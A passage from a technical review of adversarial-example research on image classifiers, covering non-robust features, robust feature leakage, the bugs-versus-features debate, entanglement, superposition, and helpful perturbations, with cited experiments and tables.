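Because the labels are random, the original inputs tend to cancel in the first term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the training set grows. Each perturbation contributes εu whatever its label, so the perturbations don't cancel. With enough data, w′ therefore points along u, and the new classifier agrees with the old one on natural inputs, however small ε is.

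With fixed labels, t is always −y. The first term is then exactly −m, and the weights become

$$w' = (\epsilon - \|m\|)\,u$$

The new classifier agrees with the old one only if ε is larger than ‖m‖. Otherwise it gives the opposite answer on every input. The length ‖m‖ is the average of y(u·x), which measures how strongly the feature u·x correlates with the label. The worst perturbation lowers that average by ε, so the feature is non-robust exactly when ε > ‖m‖. In this example, a classifier can generalise from random labels through either a robust or a non-robust feature, but from fixed labels only through a non-robust one.

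Similar results hold for simple neural networks, which aren't linear. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, analyse a network with one hidden layer and training samples at right angles to one another. They show that perturbations contain enough class information for the network to generalise, even if each one changes only a few pixels. Under mild conditions, the decision boundary that the network learns from perturbations matches the one it learns from ordinary samples, except in certain regions. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same three researchers, is closer to practice because it covers any data distribution, including photographs, which aren't at right angles to one another. It shows that when the network is wide, a classifier trained on mislabelled adversarial examples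 makes the same predictions as one trained on correctly labelled clean samples.

A classifier that learns from perturbations picks up whatever the original classifier relied on, including cues that mislead it on particular photographs. If the two classifiers make the same predictions, they also make the same mistakes. Some of these cues can therefore still cause errors on some images even when average accuracy on the test set is good.

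### Do robust features leak into the perturbations?

With random target labels, the perturbations may contain robust features as well as non-robust ones. A perturbation within the budget can't reverse a robust feature, but it can shift one slightly towards the target class. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a budget of 0.1. The feature is initially uncorrelated with the random labels, and the attack raises the correlation to about 0.1. A network that learns this weak correlation can then use the feature on natural images, where it is at full strength and separates cats from dogs perfectly.

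In *Robust Feature Leakage*, a *Distill* comment on the original experiments, Goh (2019) measured how much this could matter. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and took its ten features, one for each class. Because the features are linear, he could prove that they are robust within an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on the random-label set using only these ten features, and it scored 23.5% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set.

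Goh describes this as at least 23.5 points out of 88. However, the 88% matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and the network trained on CIFAR-10's random-label set scored 63.3%. Guessing gives 10%, so his robust features reach 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound, since nonlinear robust features might leak more. It also measures only what a classifier could get from leaked features, which a network might not use if it had access to stronger non-robust patterns.

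On the fixed-label set, the same ten features gave 6.81% accuracy, which is below chance, as the linear example predicts. A cat image labelled "deer" still has the visible features of a cat, and the small perturbation towards "deer" can't outweigh them. A classifier that relies on robust features therefore learns to associate cat features with "deer" and fails on natural images. Goh accepts that non-robust features probably account for most of the 43.7%. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed-label set partly to deal with leakage.

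Two further checks by Ilyas and colleagues support this. They first tested the fixed-label network on a test set with shifted labels, where "deer" is the correct answer for a cat. Its accuracy was 16.2%, against 43.7% with the true labels, so it had mostly followed the patterns in the perturbations, even though the visible content also predicted its training labels. In the second check, they rebuilt both relabelled sets with perturbations computed on a robust network.

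| Network used to compute the perturbations | Random-label set, true test labels | Fixed-label set, true test labels | Fixed-label set, shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

Perturbations computed on a robust network contain few strong non-robust patterns, so the network trained on the fixed-label version learned from visible content instead. It gave the shifted label for 65.5% of natural images. The network trained on the random-label version scored 25.2%, which is well above chance, but leaked robust features could explain this result, since it is close to Goh's figure.

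Results on the fixed-label set also rule out the earlier construction in which a non-robust feature is the sum of a useful robust signal and useless noise. An attack on such a feature would change only the noise, so a network trained with fixed labels would associate the robust signal with the wrong class and score below chance on natural images.

Leakage therefore can't explain the fixed-label result, but it makes the random-label result harder to interpret. The random-label accuracy of 63.3% is probably too high as a measure of what non-robust features can do alone, because some robust features help. The fixed-label accuracy of 43.7% is probably too low, because robust features pull the network towards the wrong class.

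### Learning from wrong labels without any perturbation

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether perturbations are needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then relabelled all 50,000 training images with this network's predictions and deleted every image it had labelled correctly. That left 18,768 unmodified photographs, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set.

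In another experiment, Wallace used a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, with a test accuracy of 99.1%, to label pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. A dress might get the label "8", for example. A new network trained only on these images and labels recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits. This rose to 94.5% when he adjusted the brightness statistics of the clothing images to match MNIST.

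Wallace explains both results as distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. The incorrect labels still contain information about the network that produced them. For example, a half-trained network may label a horse as a frog because the background is green, and a new network trained on that label can learn that frogs tend to appear on green backgrounds. He considers training on adversarial examples a special case of learning from prediction errors.

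In response, Engstrom and colleagues point out that their results hold when the new network has a different architecture, so it can't be copying the old one's weights. They conclude that it must be learning features, as their hypothesis says, and that these features must generalise because the new network does. They also argue that agreement with the old network isn't enough to reproduce it, citing *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which constructs perturbations that fool a network but from which a new one learns little of use.

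The two sides disagree mainly about how to describe the result. In the random-label set, Ilyas and colleagues picked each target label independently of the image, so the unmodified part of a photograph contains no information about its label. Everything the new network learned about the classes must have come through the perturbations. Wallace's experiments show that a model can also generalise from unperturbed, mislabelled images that the old network had misclassified. But those images may contain both robust and non-robust features, so good test accuracy after training on wrong labels doesn't by itself show which kind the model learned. The evidence for non-robust features comes from how Ilyas and colleagues built the relabelled sets, especially the fixed-label set, where learning from the visible content would lower test accuracy.

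### Are the patterns useful to other learning methods?

All of these experiments used supervised learning, in which the network trains on labelled images. Li and colleagues argue that a feature that helps only in supervised learning is a shortcut and shouldn't be called useful. They added three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in, and diffusion models learn to remove added noise.

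They built a robust and a non-robust training set by matching representations, as in the robustified set and its control, and limited the changes in the non-robust set to an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. After training a network with each method, they fitted a linear classifier to its representations and measured accuracy on the original test images. To make the methods comparable, they divided each accuracy by the one that the same method achieves with natural training images:

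$$\text{relative usefulness} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on the altered set}}{\text{accuracy after training on natural images}}$$

On Tiny ImageNet, non-robust features kept much of their value under supervised learning but lost most of it under the other methods.

| Training set | Supervised | Contrastive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust features | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.861 |
| Non-robust features | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.141 |

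The paper also gives 0.134 as the lowest non-robust score across all four methods, but the contrastive score of 0.074 is lower, so one of the two is probably a misprint. Both are far below the supervised score. On CIFAR-10, the lowest scores were 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones.

Non-robust features also transferred poorly from contrastive and diffusion models to supervised ones. When Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features of CIFAR-10 from a contrastive network, a new contrastive network trained on them reached 60.02% accuracy, but a supervised one reached only 18.71%. Features from a diffusion model gave 31.08% with another diffusion model and 14.07% with supervised learning. Attacking the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, whereas attacking the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. But a simplified contrastive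 attack lowered accuracy to 33.20%, so the separation between methods is partial.

These results don't refute the earlier ones, because the formal definition of usefulness only requires a feature to correlate with the label. The low scores may also have arisen simply because a method that never sees labels mostly represents an image's visible content. In the non-robust set, that content comes from a randomly chosen image and is unrelated to the label, while the pattern that predicts the label is very faint. The representation therefore gives the linear classifier little information about the label. A pattern could be reliably present in natural photographs and still score badly on this test.

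We can draw only limited conclusions about a particular model from the study. CLIP, for example, learned by matching images with text instead of predicting class labels, so it may not use the non-robust features that supervised networks find in CIFAR-10. These experiments therefore can't show what a defence for CLIP removes.

### Medical images

Support for the idea that ordinary inputs contain useful non-robust features extends beyond everyday photographs. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that includes tissue slides, chest X-rays, CT slices and ultrasound scans. For each dataset, they trained a convolutional network, took the training images it classified correctly, perturbed them towards random classes within an ℓ∞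 budget of 4/255, and trained a new network on the perturbed images. They report balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight however many images it has.

On the unmodified test sets, all five new networks did well above chance. The network for tissue slides scored 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing, and the one for pneumonia in chest X-rays scored 81.62%, compared with 50%. Changing the budget to 8/255 did not change the overall pattern. But Mouton and colleagues used only random labels, so leaked robust features may account for some of this accuracy, and without a fixed-label experiment, we can't tell how much.

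They also tested networks that had to rely mainly on robust features. They trained these with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions under attack. Clean accuracy fell on all five datasets, by 2 to 12 points. Adversarial training usually improved accuracy on test images artificially corrupted by, for example, blur, noise or JPEG compression. The table shows results for two of the datasets.

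| Dataset and test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, unmodified | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans, unmodified | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

The reversal fits the earlier calculation, in which weak features stop predicting the label when the test data differ from the training data. Adversarial training's 33-point gain on corrupted retinal scans therefore isn't evidence of harmful patterns in the original scans, where the same defence lowered performance by about 10 points. The exception was chest X-rays, where adversarial training didn't improve performance on corrupted images.

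Mouton and colleagues compared two separately trained networks, so the 12-point loss on tissue slides is a net figure, and some slides may have gone from misclassified to correctly classified. To find out whether a non-robust pattern is harmful in a given image, a researcher would have to remove it from that image and run the same classifier again. The training experiments don't alter their test images, so they are good evidence that useful patterns exist but can't show on which images those patterns mislead the classifier.

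## Do perturbations use patterns in the data or quirks of one model?

The training experiments show that ordinary perturbations contain patterns that help classify natural photographs. But a perturbation can also change a prediction without using any such pattern. Training constrains a network's output on the training images and, less directly, on images like them. One network may happen to misclassify a slightly altered photograph that another network, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, classifies correctly.

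If an attack exploits a blind spot in one model, a defence that blocks it has repaired the model or undone the attack, and the defence's success is no evidence about natural images. Even when the perturbation is made of natural patterns, that success is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, if an attack adds the fine grain of dog fur to a photograph of a cat, a defence that removes the grain only restores the original photograph.

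### Perturbations that fool only one model

Nakkiran built perturbations that exploit only the blind spots of a single network. He trained a ResNet-18, f, on CIFAR-10, then ten more, f₁ to f₁₀, from new random starting weights. For an image with true label y and target label t, his attack looks for an x′ within the budget that minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

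The first term pushes f towards the target, and the second keeps the other ten networks at the true label.

A linear example with labels +1 and −1 shows why this removes natural patterns from the perturbation. Suppose each network has weights u + v, where u is what all the networks learn from the data and v is a deviation specific to one network. When the weights of the ten other networks are averaged, their deviations nearly cancel, which leaves u. The attack adds t(u + v) to push f towards t, and adds −tu to keep the others at y, which equals −t. If the two pushes are equally strong, u cancels and the sum is tv, which contains only the deviation of f.

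Nakkiran then tested whether his perturbations fooled a newly trained network and whether a network could learn from them. For the second test, he repeated the fixed-label experiment, in which every image gets the label of the next class.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Fixed-label training, true test labels | Fixed-label training, shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
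| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran used perturbation budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2, the latter five times the ℓ2 budget of the original experiment. His perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new one. A network trained on the perturbed images learned their visible content rather than the perturbations, so it gave the shifted label to about three quarters of natural images. Nakkiran concludes that whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how one finds them, because standard PGD finds features although bugs are also abundant.

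He also showed that vulnerability can arise when the data contain no fragile patterns. In his "adversarial squares" problem, a network must distinguish all-black from all-white images, with pixel values of −1 or +1, a little pixel noise and wrong labels on 10% of the images. A linear classifier can solve this problem and withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the same images, the network was robust.

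### The dispute over the definition

Nakkiran also objects that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. For every robust feature f, he argues, we can construct a non-robust feature f′ that equals f on every natural image and −f on every other image. Then f′ is exactly as useful as f, but almost any perturbation reverses its sign.

Suppose a classifier relies on f′ and a defence replaces it with f. Accuracy under attack rises from C, perhaps zero, to a much higher D, while the prediction on every natural image stays the same, so B equals A. The feature f′ meets the definition of non-robust, but the defence had nothing to remove from natural images.

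In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can come from bugs, and list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not intend to make. They claim that useful non-robust features exist and cause at least part of the vulnerability, so fixing bugs won't remove all of it. Nakkiran's perturbations didn't transfer, and networks couldn't learn from them. Engstrom and colleagues take this as support for the view of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations transfer because models share non-robust features. Both sides therefore agree about the experiments, but how much of an ordinary attack's success comes from each source is still an open question.

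### Measuring the mixture

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure this. They use "adversarial bug" for an adversarial example that works without adding or removing any feature of the data. Their metric compares how a group of networks responds to an image before and after the attack. For each attacked network they trained four others in the same way from different random starts, and averaged the outputs of the four into a single prediction f̃. Each output is a list of probabilities, one per class. The Jensen–Shannon distance, JS, measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are identical. The metric is

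$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x_{adv})\right)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

where ρ is the average distance between the ensemble's outputs for natural images of the original class y and natural images of the class t that the attacked model now predicts. Dividing by ρ corrects for the fact that more confident networks give larger distances. A value near 1 means that the attack changed the ensemble's output as much as replacing a cat photograph with a dog photograph would. A value near 0 means that the other networks hardly responded, and the authors then attribute the attack's success to a bug in the one network.

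To check the metric, Crawford and colleagues built relabelled training sets from perturbations that don't transfer, following Nakkiran's method. Networks trained on these sets scored 11.3% on natural test images when the training labels were random and 7.8% when they were fixed. With ordinary PGD perturbations, the scores were 62.0% and 33.4%.

In another check, the researchers attacked test images at 16/255 and then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the networks had seen in training. A network trained with these changes should rely on patterns that survive them.

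| Perturbation | Target label before the changes | Target label after the changes | Original image's label after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 100.0% | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Built not to transfer | 98.1% | 3.9% | 85.7% |

A defence that only flips or crops its input may undo most non-transferable perturbations. Accuracy under attack would then recover towards the clean baseline, even though the defence had removed nothing harmful that was in the input before the attack.

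### How the mixture changes with the budget

Crawford and colleagues used targeted PGD with 100 steps to attack a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under attack and the share of successful perturbations that barely affected the other networks (JS_Δ below 0.10).

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard network, accuracy | Standard network, JS_Δ below 0.10 | Adversarially trained, accuracy | Adversarially trained, JS_Δ below 0.10 |
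|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

On the standard network, weak attacks mostly left the other networks' outputs unchanged, while at 8/255 nearly every successful perturbation changed them too. The adversarially trained network showed the same shift at larger budgets. So did a ResNet-18 trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the share of low-scoring perturbations fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. The paper infers that bugs often need smaller perturbations than features do, and that gradient attacks favour features when the budget is large enough.

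Nakkiran's attack used the same 8/255 budget and found a non-transferable perturbation for 98.6% of images, so the 0.2% figure doesn't mean that the standard network has few bugs. The metric describes the perturbations PGD happened to find, so the mixture depends on the attack as much as on the model.

The high shares at small budgets may also include weak uses of natural patterns that the metric counts as bugs. A very small perturbation might shift a genuine, shared feature only slightly. If the image was already close to the attacked network's decision boundary, that shift could change its prediction while the other four networks' outputs barely changed. The check with flips and crops doesn't settle this, because the researchers applied it to perturbations built not to transfer, at 16/255, and not to ordinary ones at 1/255.

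Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) provides better evidence that bugs are a separate weakness. This training method keeps the loss low when the network's weights, rather than its inputs, change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, SAM raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of successful perturbations with a JS_Δ below 0.01 fell from 23.1% to 0.5%. But the average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to manipulate the shared features stayed at about 3/255, compared with 13/255 for the adversarially trained network. SAM seems to remove bugs but leave the non-robust features in place.

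Earlier work that Crawford and colleagues cite found that SAM provides this modest robustness without lowering clean accuracy. Their adversarially trained network scored 87.8% on clean images, compared with 94.1% for the standard one. We'd expect this if giving up useful features lowers accuracy on natural images but repairing bugs doesn't, though SAM and adversarial training also differ in other ways.

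### What the metric assumes

The metric assumes that networks which differ only in their random starting weights learn the same features of the data but have different bugs. Crawford and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for some architectures and datasets, particularly where performance varies a lot between training runs. They also think that bugs and features lie on a spectrum, and that some feature information may leak into perturbations designed to exclude it.

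The assumption can fail in two ways. If all five networks share a flaw because they have the same architecture, a perturbation that exploits it will shift the whole ensemble's output, and the metric will wrongly classify the flaw as a feature of the data. The metric will also wrongly classify a real pattern as a bug if the attacked network has learned it but the other four have not.

A perturbation's score can depend on which networks are in the ensemble. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between supervised networks and networks trained without labels, such as contrastive ones. A perturbation that scores near 1 with four supervised ResNets might therefore score much lower with an ensemble of contrastive networks on the same photographs. Transfer within one training recipe suggests that a perturbation uses something networks reliably learn under that recipe.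 We still need a learning test like Nakkiran's to show that whatever the perturbation uses predicts labels in natural images.

### Non-robust features in robustified images

Crawford and colleagues also used the metric on networks trained with robustified images, the altered photographs meant to contain mainly robust features. Ordinary training on these images gave a network with 84.5% clean accuracy, close to the adversarially trained network's 87.8%. Under attack, its accuracy was much lower than the adversarially trained network's. At 3/255 it was 42.2% compared with 83.2%, and at 8/255 it was 2.0% compared with 61.6%.

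Li and colleagues take such a gap to mean that robust features alone aren't enough to make a model robust. Adversarial bugs could explain why, since ordinary training on robust features might not protect against them. But at 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful perturbations on this network had a JS_Δ below 0.10. Most of the successful perturbations changed features that the other networks in the ensemble had also learned, so this network must have learned non-robust features from images meant to exclude them.

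To confirm this, the researchers ran the robustifying procedure again, using the newly trained network's representation. As with a standard network, the new images looked mostly like the photographs the search started from rather than the ones they were meant to match.

Crawford and colleagues explain that a robust feature can contain useful non-robust ones. Even when a dog is clearly visible in an image, a network trained in the ordinary way can still learn a small, fragile part of the dog's appearance. They therefore attribute the gap to the attempt to put robust features into a dataset, because the features a network learns also depend on how it processes the images.

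The ensemble members were trained in the same way as the attacked network, possibly on the same robustified images. If so, the patterns they share could be artefacts of the procedure that made those images rather than patterns in natural photographs. The network's 84.5% accuracy on natural images shows that much of what it learned occurs in them, but the attacked patterns could still be artefacts.

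For a defence, the result means that whether an image is free of non-robust features depends on the classifier as well as the image. A filter might keep only what one robust network uses, and another classifier could still use fragile patterns in the output.

### Entangled features

The idea that robust features contain non-robust ones comes partly from Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon's *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021). They ask whether a non-robust feature responds to a dataset artefact unrelated to anything a person would use, or to a small part of a larger, meaningful pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose. In the second case, they call the features entangled.

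Their test combined the two kinds of altered data from the training experiments. They trained classifiers on the random-label and fixed-label sets to make them rely on non-robust features. They then tested these classifiers on robustified test images, in which only the features of an adversarially trained network should predict the label. If non-robust features were separate artefacts, these images shouldn't contain them. A classifier trained on the random-label set should then score at chance, and one trained on the fixed-label set should score below chance, because it has learned to link robust features to the wrong classes.

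Both classifiers scored above chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the random-label classifier reached 21.4% to 23.4% and the fixed-label classifier 11.1% to 14.3%, depending on the budget used to train the robust network. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%, the fixed-label classifier reached 21.8% to 24.4%. Springer and colleagues treat the fixed-label scores as a lower bound on what entangled features contribute.

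The CIFAR-10 margin is small, and the argument assumes that robustified images contain no separate non-robust patterns. The robust network that supplied the features may use some fragile artefacts, in which case the procedure would have copied them into the images. Crawford and colleagues found that ordinary networks learn non-robust features from robustified images. Entanglement would explain this result, but so would leftover artefacts.

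Springer and colleagues also found signs that a standard network has many features that other networks don't share. They robustified the CIFAR-10 test images with several networks, then tested another standard ResNet-50 on the results. It classified 58.3% correctly when the features came from a standard network and 79.9% when they came from one adversarially trained at a small ℓ2 budget of 1/16. A little adversarial training therefore made a network's features easier for other networks to recognise. It also made perturbations transfer better. Attacks towards a chosen class mostly failed on other architectures when computed on a standard network, but succeeded much more often when computed on a slightly robust one.

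If non-robust features are mostly entangled, a defence does not simply strip a layer of noise from a photograph. Blurring the texture of a dog's nose removes real evidence that the animal is a dog. The larger pattern may make up for the loss, but there is no reason to expect a gain on average.

### Sorting a network's units

*Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2022) appears to show such a gain. The researchers sorted the internal units of adversarially trained networks into robust and non-robust ones. They added random noise to every unit in the output of the last convolutional layer, adjusting the amount for each unit to balance keeping the predicted label correct with keeping the noisy output similar to the original. A unit counted as robust if it could take more noise than a set threshold. The researchers then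 set all the other units to zero and measured accuracy again.

The results for VGG-16, one of their two architectures, on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Images | All units | Robust units only | Non-robust units only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 79.73% | 99.87% | 34.82% |
| Attacked with PGD | 44.71% | 99.38% | 20.64% |

Removing the non-robust units seems to raise accuracy on unmodified images by 20 points. On Tiny ImageNet, removing them raised it from 33.98% to 83.11%. If a defence could do this, the inference would be right for these networks.

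But the sorting depends on the true label, because the noise levels come from minimising a loss that contains the correct answer for each image. For example, a network might have ten units that each predict "cat" or "dog", and for a photograph of a cat, four might predict "cat" and six "dog". Someone who knows the answer can keep the four correct units and discard the rest, and can do the same for any image with at least one correct prediction. Accuracy will be nearly perfect, but no defence could use this method, because a defence doesn't have the label. The researchers reused each clean image's selection for its attacked version, so the 99.38% also depends on the true label.

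Kim and colleagues also report that the non-robust units of successfully attacked images predict the attack's wrong label in 93% to 98% of cases on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and in 56% to 66% on Tiny ImageNet. They conclude that these units are the main cause of adversarial examples. Some of this agreement probably comes from how they selected the units, since removing units that support the true label leaves those that support the wrong one.

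Their attacks suggest that the separation is incomplete. An attack designed to amplify the gradients of non-robust units lowered VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.7% to 27.4%, but the version aimed at robust units still lowered it to 35.9%. An attacker can evidently still exploit units that tolerate random noise inside the network.

Kim and colleagues also generated images that strongly activate each group of units, and found recognisable objects in both. They contrast this with Ilyas and colleagues' view that people can't understand non-robust features. Entanglement would explain why non-robust features are recognisable, but the main experiments used adversarially trained networks, whose features are usually easier to interpret than those of standard networks.

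### Superposition

The explanations proposed in these studies involve patterns or faulty regions of a model. A more recent one involves how a network stores its features. Interpretability researchers often treat a layer's activity as a sum of directions, one per feature, each scaled by how strongly that feature is present. A layer with 20 units can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, in which each active feature slightly activates the others.

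On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the interference is small and the network can learn to suppress it. An attacker can activate many interfering features together. Suppose that m features each overlap with a target feature by an amount c, and that the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε to spread over them. Each one changes by ε/√m, and the total effect on the target is

$$m \cdot \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt m}\cdot c = \epsilon\, c\,\sqrt m$$

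With c = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, changing one feature moves the target by 0.05, while spreading the same budget over 400 features moves it by 1.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, apart from a dip when features were stored in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In the networks they compared in detail, interference between features was on average about twice as strong without adversarial training as with it.

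Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that reconstruct a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large set, on ResNet-18 image classifiers. Reconstruction should be worse when more features overlap, and they found smaller errors for adversarially trained classifiers. PGD examples also activated more of the autoencoder's features than clean images did, averaging 351 against 126 in the classifier's last stage. The single-step FGSM attack raised the average only to 128. Reconstruction error is an imperfect measure of superposition, because a layer whose activity varied along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much superposition contributes in real models compared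 with other causes.

The experiments in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), on toy models and vision transformers, support the claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they do not establish that it is necessary.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this account to non-robust features. He used the same kind of small network with 30 high-amplitude features, which he called robust, and 70 low-amplitude features, which he called non-robust. At every level of sparsity he tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels of sparsity, the normally trained network kept all 100 features.

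The set-up almost guarantees this striking match. A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2 in this data. The attack budget was 10% of the average length of an input, about 0.9 or more, so an attacker could overwrite any of these features several times over. The network also had to reconstruct its input rather than predict labels, so "non-robust" here means weak and easily overwritten. Elimadi calls the set-up an approximation and says the next step is to test the idea in real models.

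### Where the accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement disappears when we separate claims about existence from claims about cause. Both sides accept that Nakkiran's bugs and Ilyas and colleagues' features can exist in the same network. The entanglement and superposition accounts can also both be true, because entanglement describes what non-robust features look like in an image and superposition describes how a network stores them.

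Kim and colleagues' claim that they can completely separate robust from non-robust features inside a network is harder to reconcile with Springer and colleagues' finding that the patterns behind those features overlap in the image. Both could be true, because a network could have one unit for a dog's nose and another for the whole dog, even though the nose is part of both patterns. But removing the nose from the photograph would then affect both units, so a defence that edits inputs can't separate the features as Kim and colleagues did inside the network.

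The superposition account and the original hypothesis differ on what a perturbation consists of. For Ilyas and colleagues, an attack towards "dog" adds patterns that predict dogs. For Gorton and Lewis, it may activate many features that have nothing to do with dogs but overlap with the dog feature in this network. If each network packed its features at random, such a perturbation shouldn't fool other networks or help train them to recognise natural dogs, yet ordinary PGD perturbations do both. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks encode interfering combinations of useful circuits. In the experiments in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, correlations and sparsity in the data influence how features are arranged. Networks trained on similar data would then have similar interference, which could explain why perturbations transfer. Nakkiran's non-transferable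 perturbations could exploit interference that is specific to one network, though none of these studies tests that.

Superposition could also cause errors on natural images. An unusual photograph might activate many overlapping features at once, and their combined interference could change the prediction without any attack. The error would come from how one network represented the photograph, so the photograph itself would contain no noise or misleading pattern to remove. A defence that reduced interference might correct this error but still lower overall clean accuracy, because a network with less superposition stores fewer features.

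## Perturbations computed to correct errors

An ordinary attack sometimes corrects a misclassified image by accident. Several research groups have done this deliberately, and their results show how much accuracy a small perturbation can add when the correct label is known.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, write the two problems side by side. An attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that maximises the loss on the true label y, and a helper looks for the one that minimises it:

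$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\delta\in\Delta}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\,y) \qquad\qquad \delta_{help} = \underset{\delta\in\Delta}{\arg\min}\; L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

To correct an error with PGD, each step subtracts the gradient's sign instead of adding it. The budget and step size can stay the same, and the true label is still an input. The result is the same as that of a targeted attack whose target is the correct label.

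### Correcting a network that has learned nothing

*With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) treats these hypocritical perturbations as a security threat. A "false friend" could add them to the images used to check a model before release. A bad model would then pass the check and later fail on unperturbed images.

For CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues used PGD to compute perturbations separately for each network, with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 8/255. A normally trained ResNet-18 correctly classified 94.4% of unmodified test images and 100% of perturbed ones. Another ResNet-18, trained on random labels of which about 90% were wrong, went from 9.8% accuracy, which is chance level, to 100%.

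They repeated the experiment with other architectures, including a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after the helpful perturbation.

| Training | MLP | VGG-16 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random starting weights) | 8.56% → 99.56% | 9.76% → 57.25% | 10.06% → 40.64% |
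| Images replaced with random pixels | 8.53% → 86.75% | 9.81% → 97.98% | 11.35% → 98.42% |
| Labels replaced with random ones | 9.92% → 100% | 9.94% → 99.86% | 10.21% → 100% |
| Original images and labels | 58.09% → 99.31% | 92.90% → 100% | 95.41% → 100% |

The untrained MLP can't have learned to rely on misleading patterns in photographs. Its predictions are no better than chance, yet changes of at most 8/255 to the images make nearly all of them correct. The untrained VGG-16 and WideResNet gained less, and their scores varied widely between runs. Tao and colleagues suggest that these two networks' starting weights may be badly scaled.

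A linear example shows how random weights can be enough. Give each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values a weight of +1 or −1 at random, and let the sign of the weighted sum w·x decide between two classes. If the colour values are centred on zero with a typical size of 0.25, the sum has a typical size of 0.25 × √3072, or about 14, and its sign has nothing to do with the class. Adding ε·y·sgn(w) to the image moves the sum towards the right class by

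$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \frac{8}{255}\times 3072 \approx 96$$

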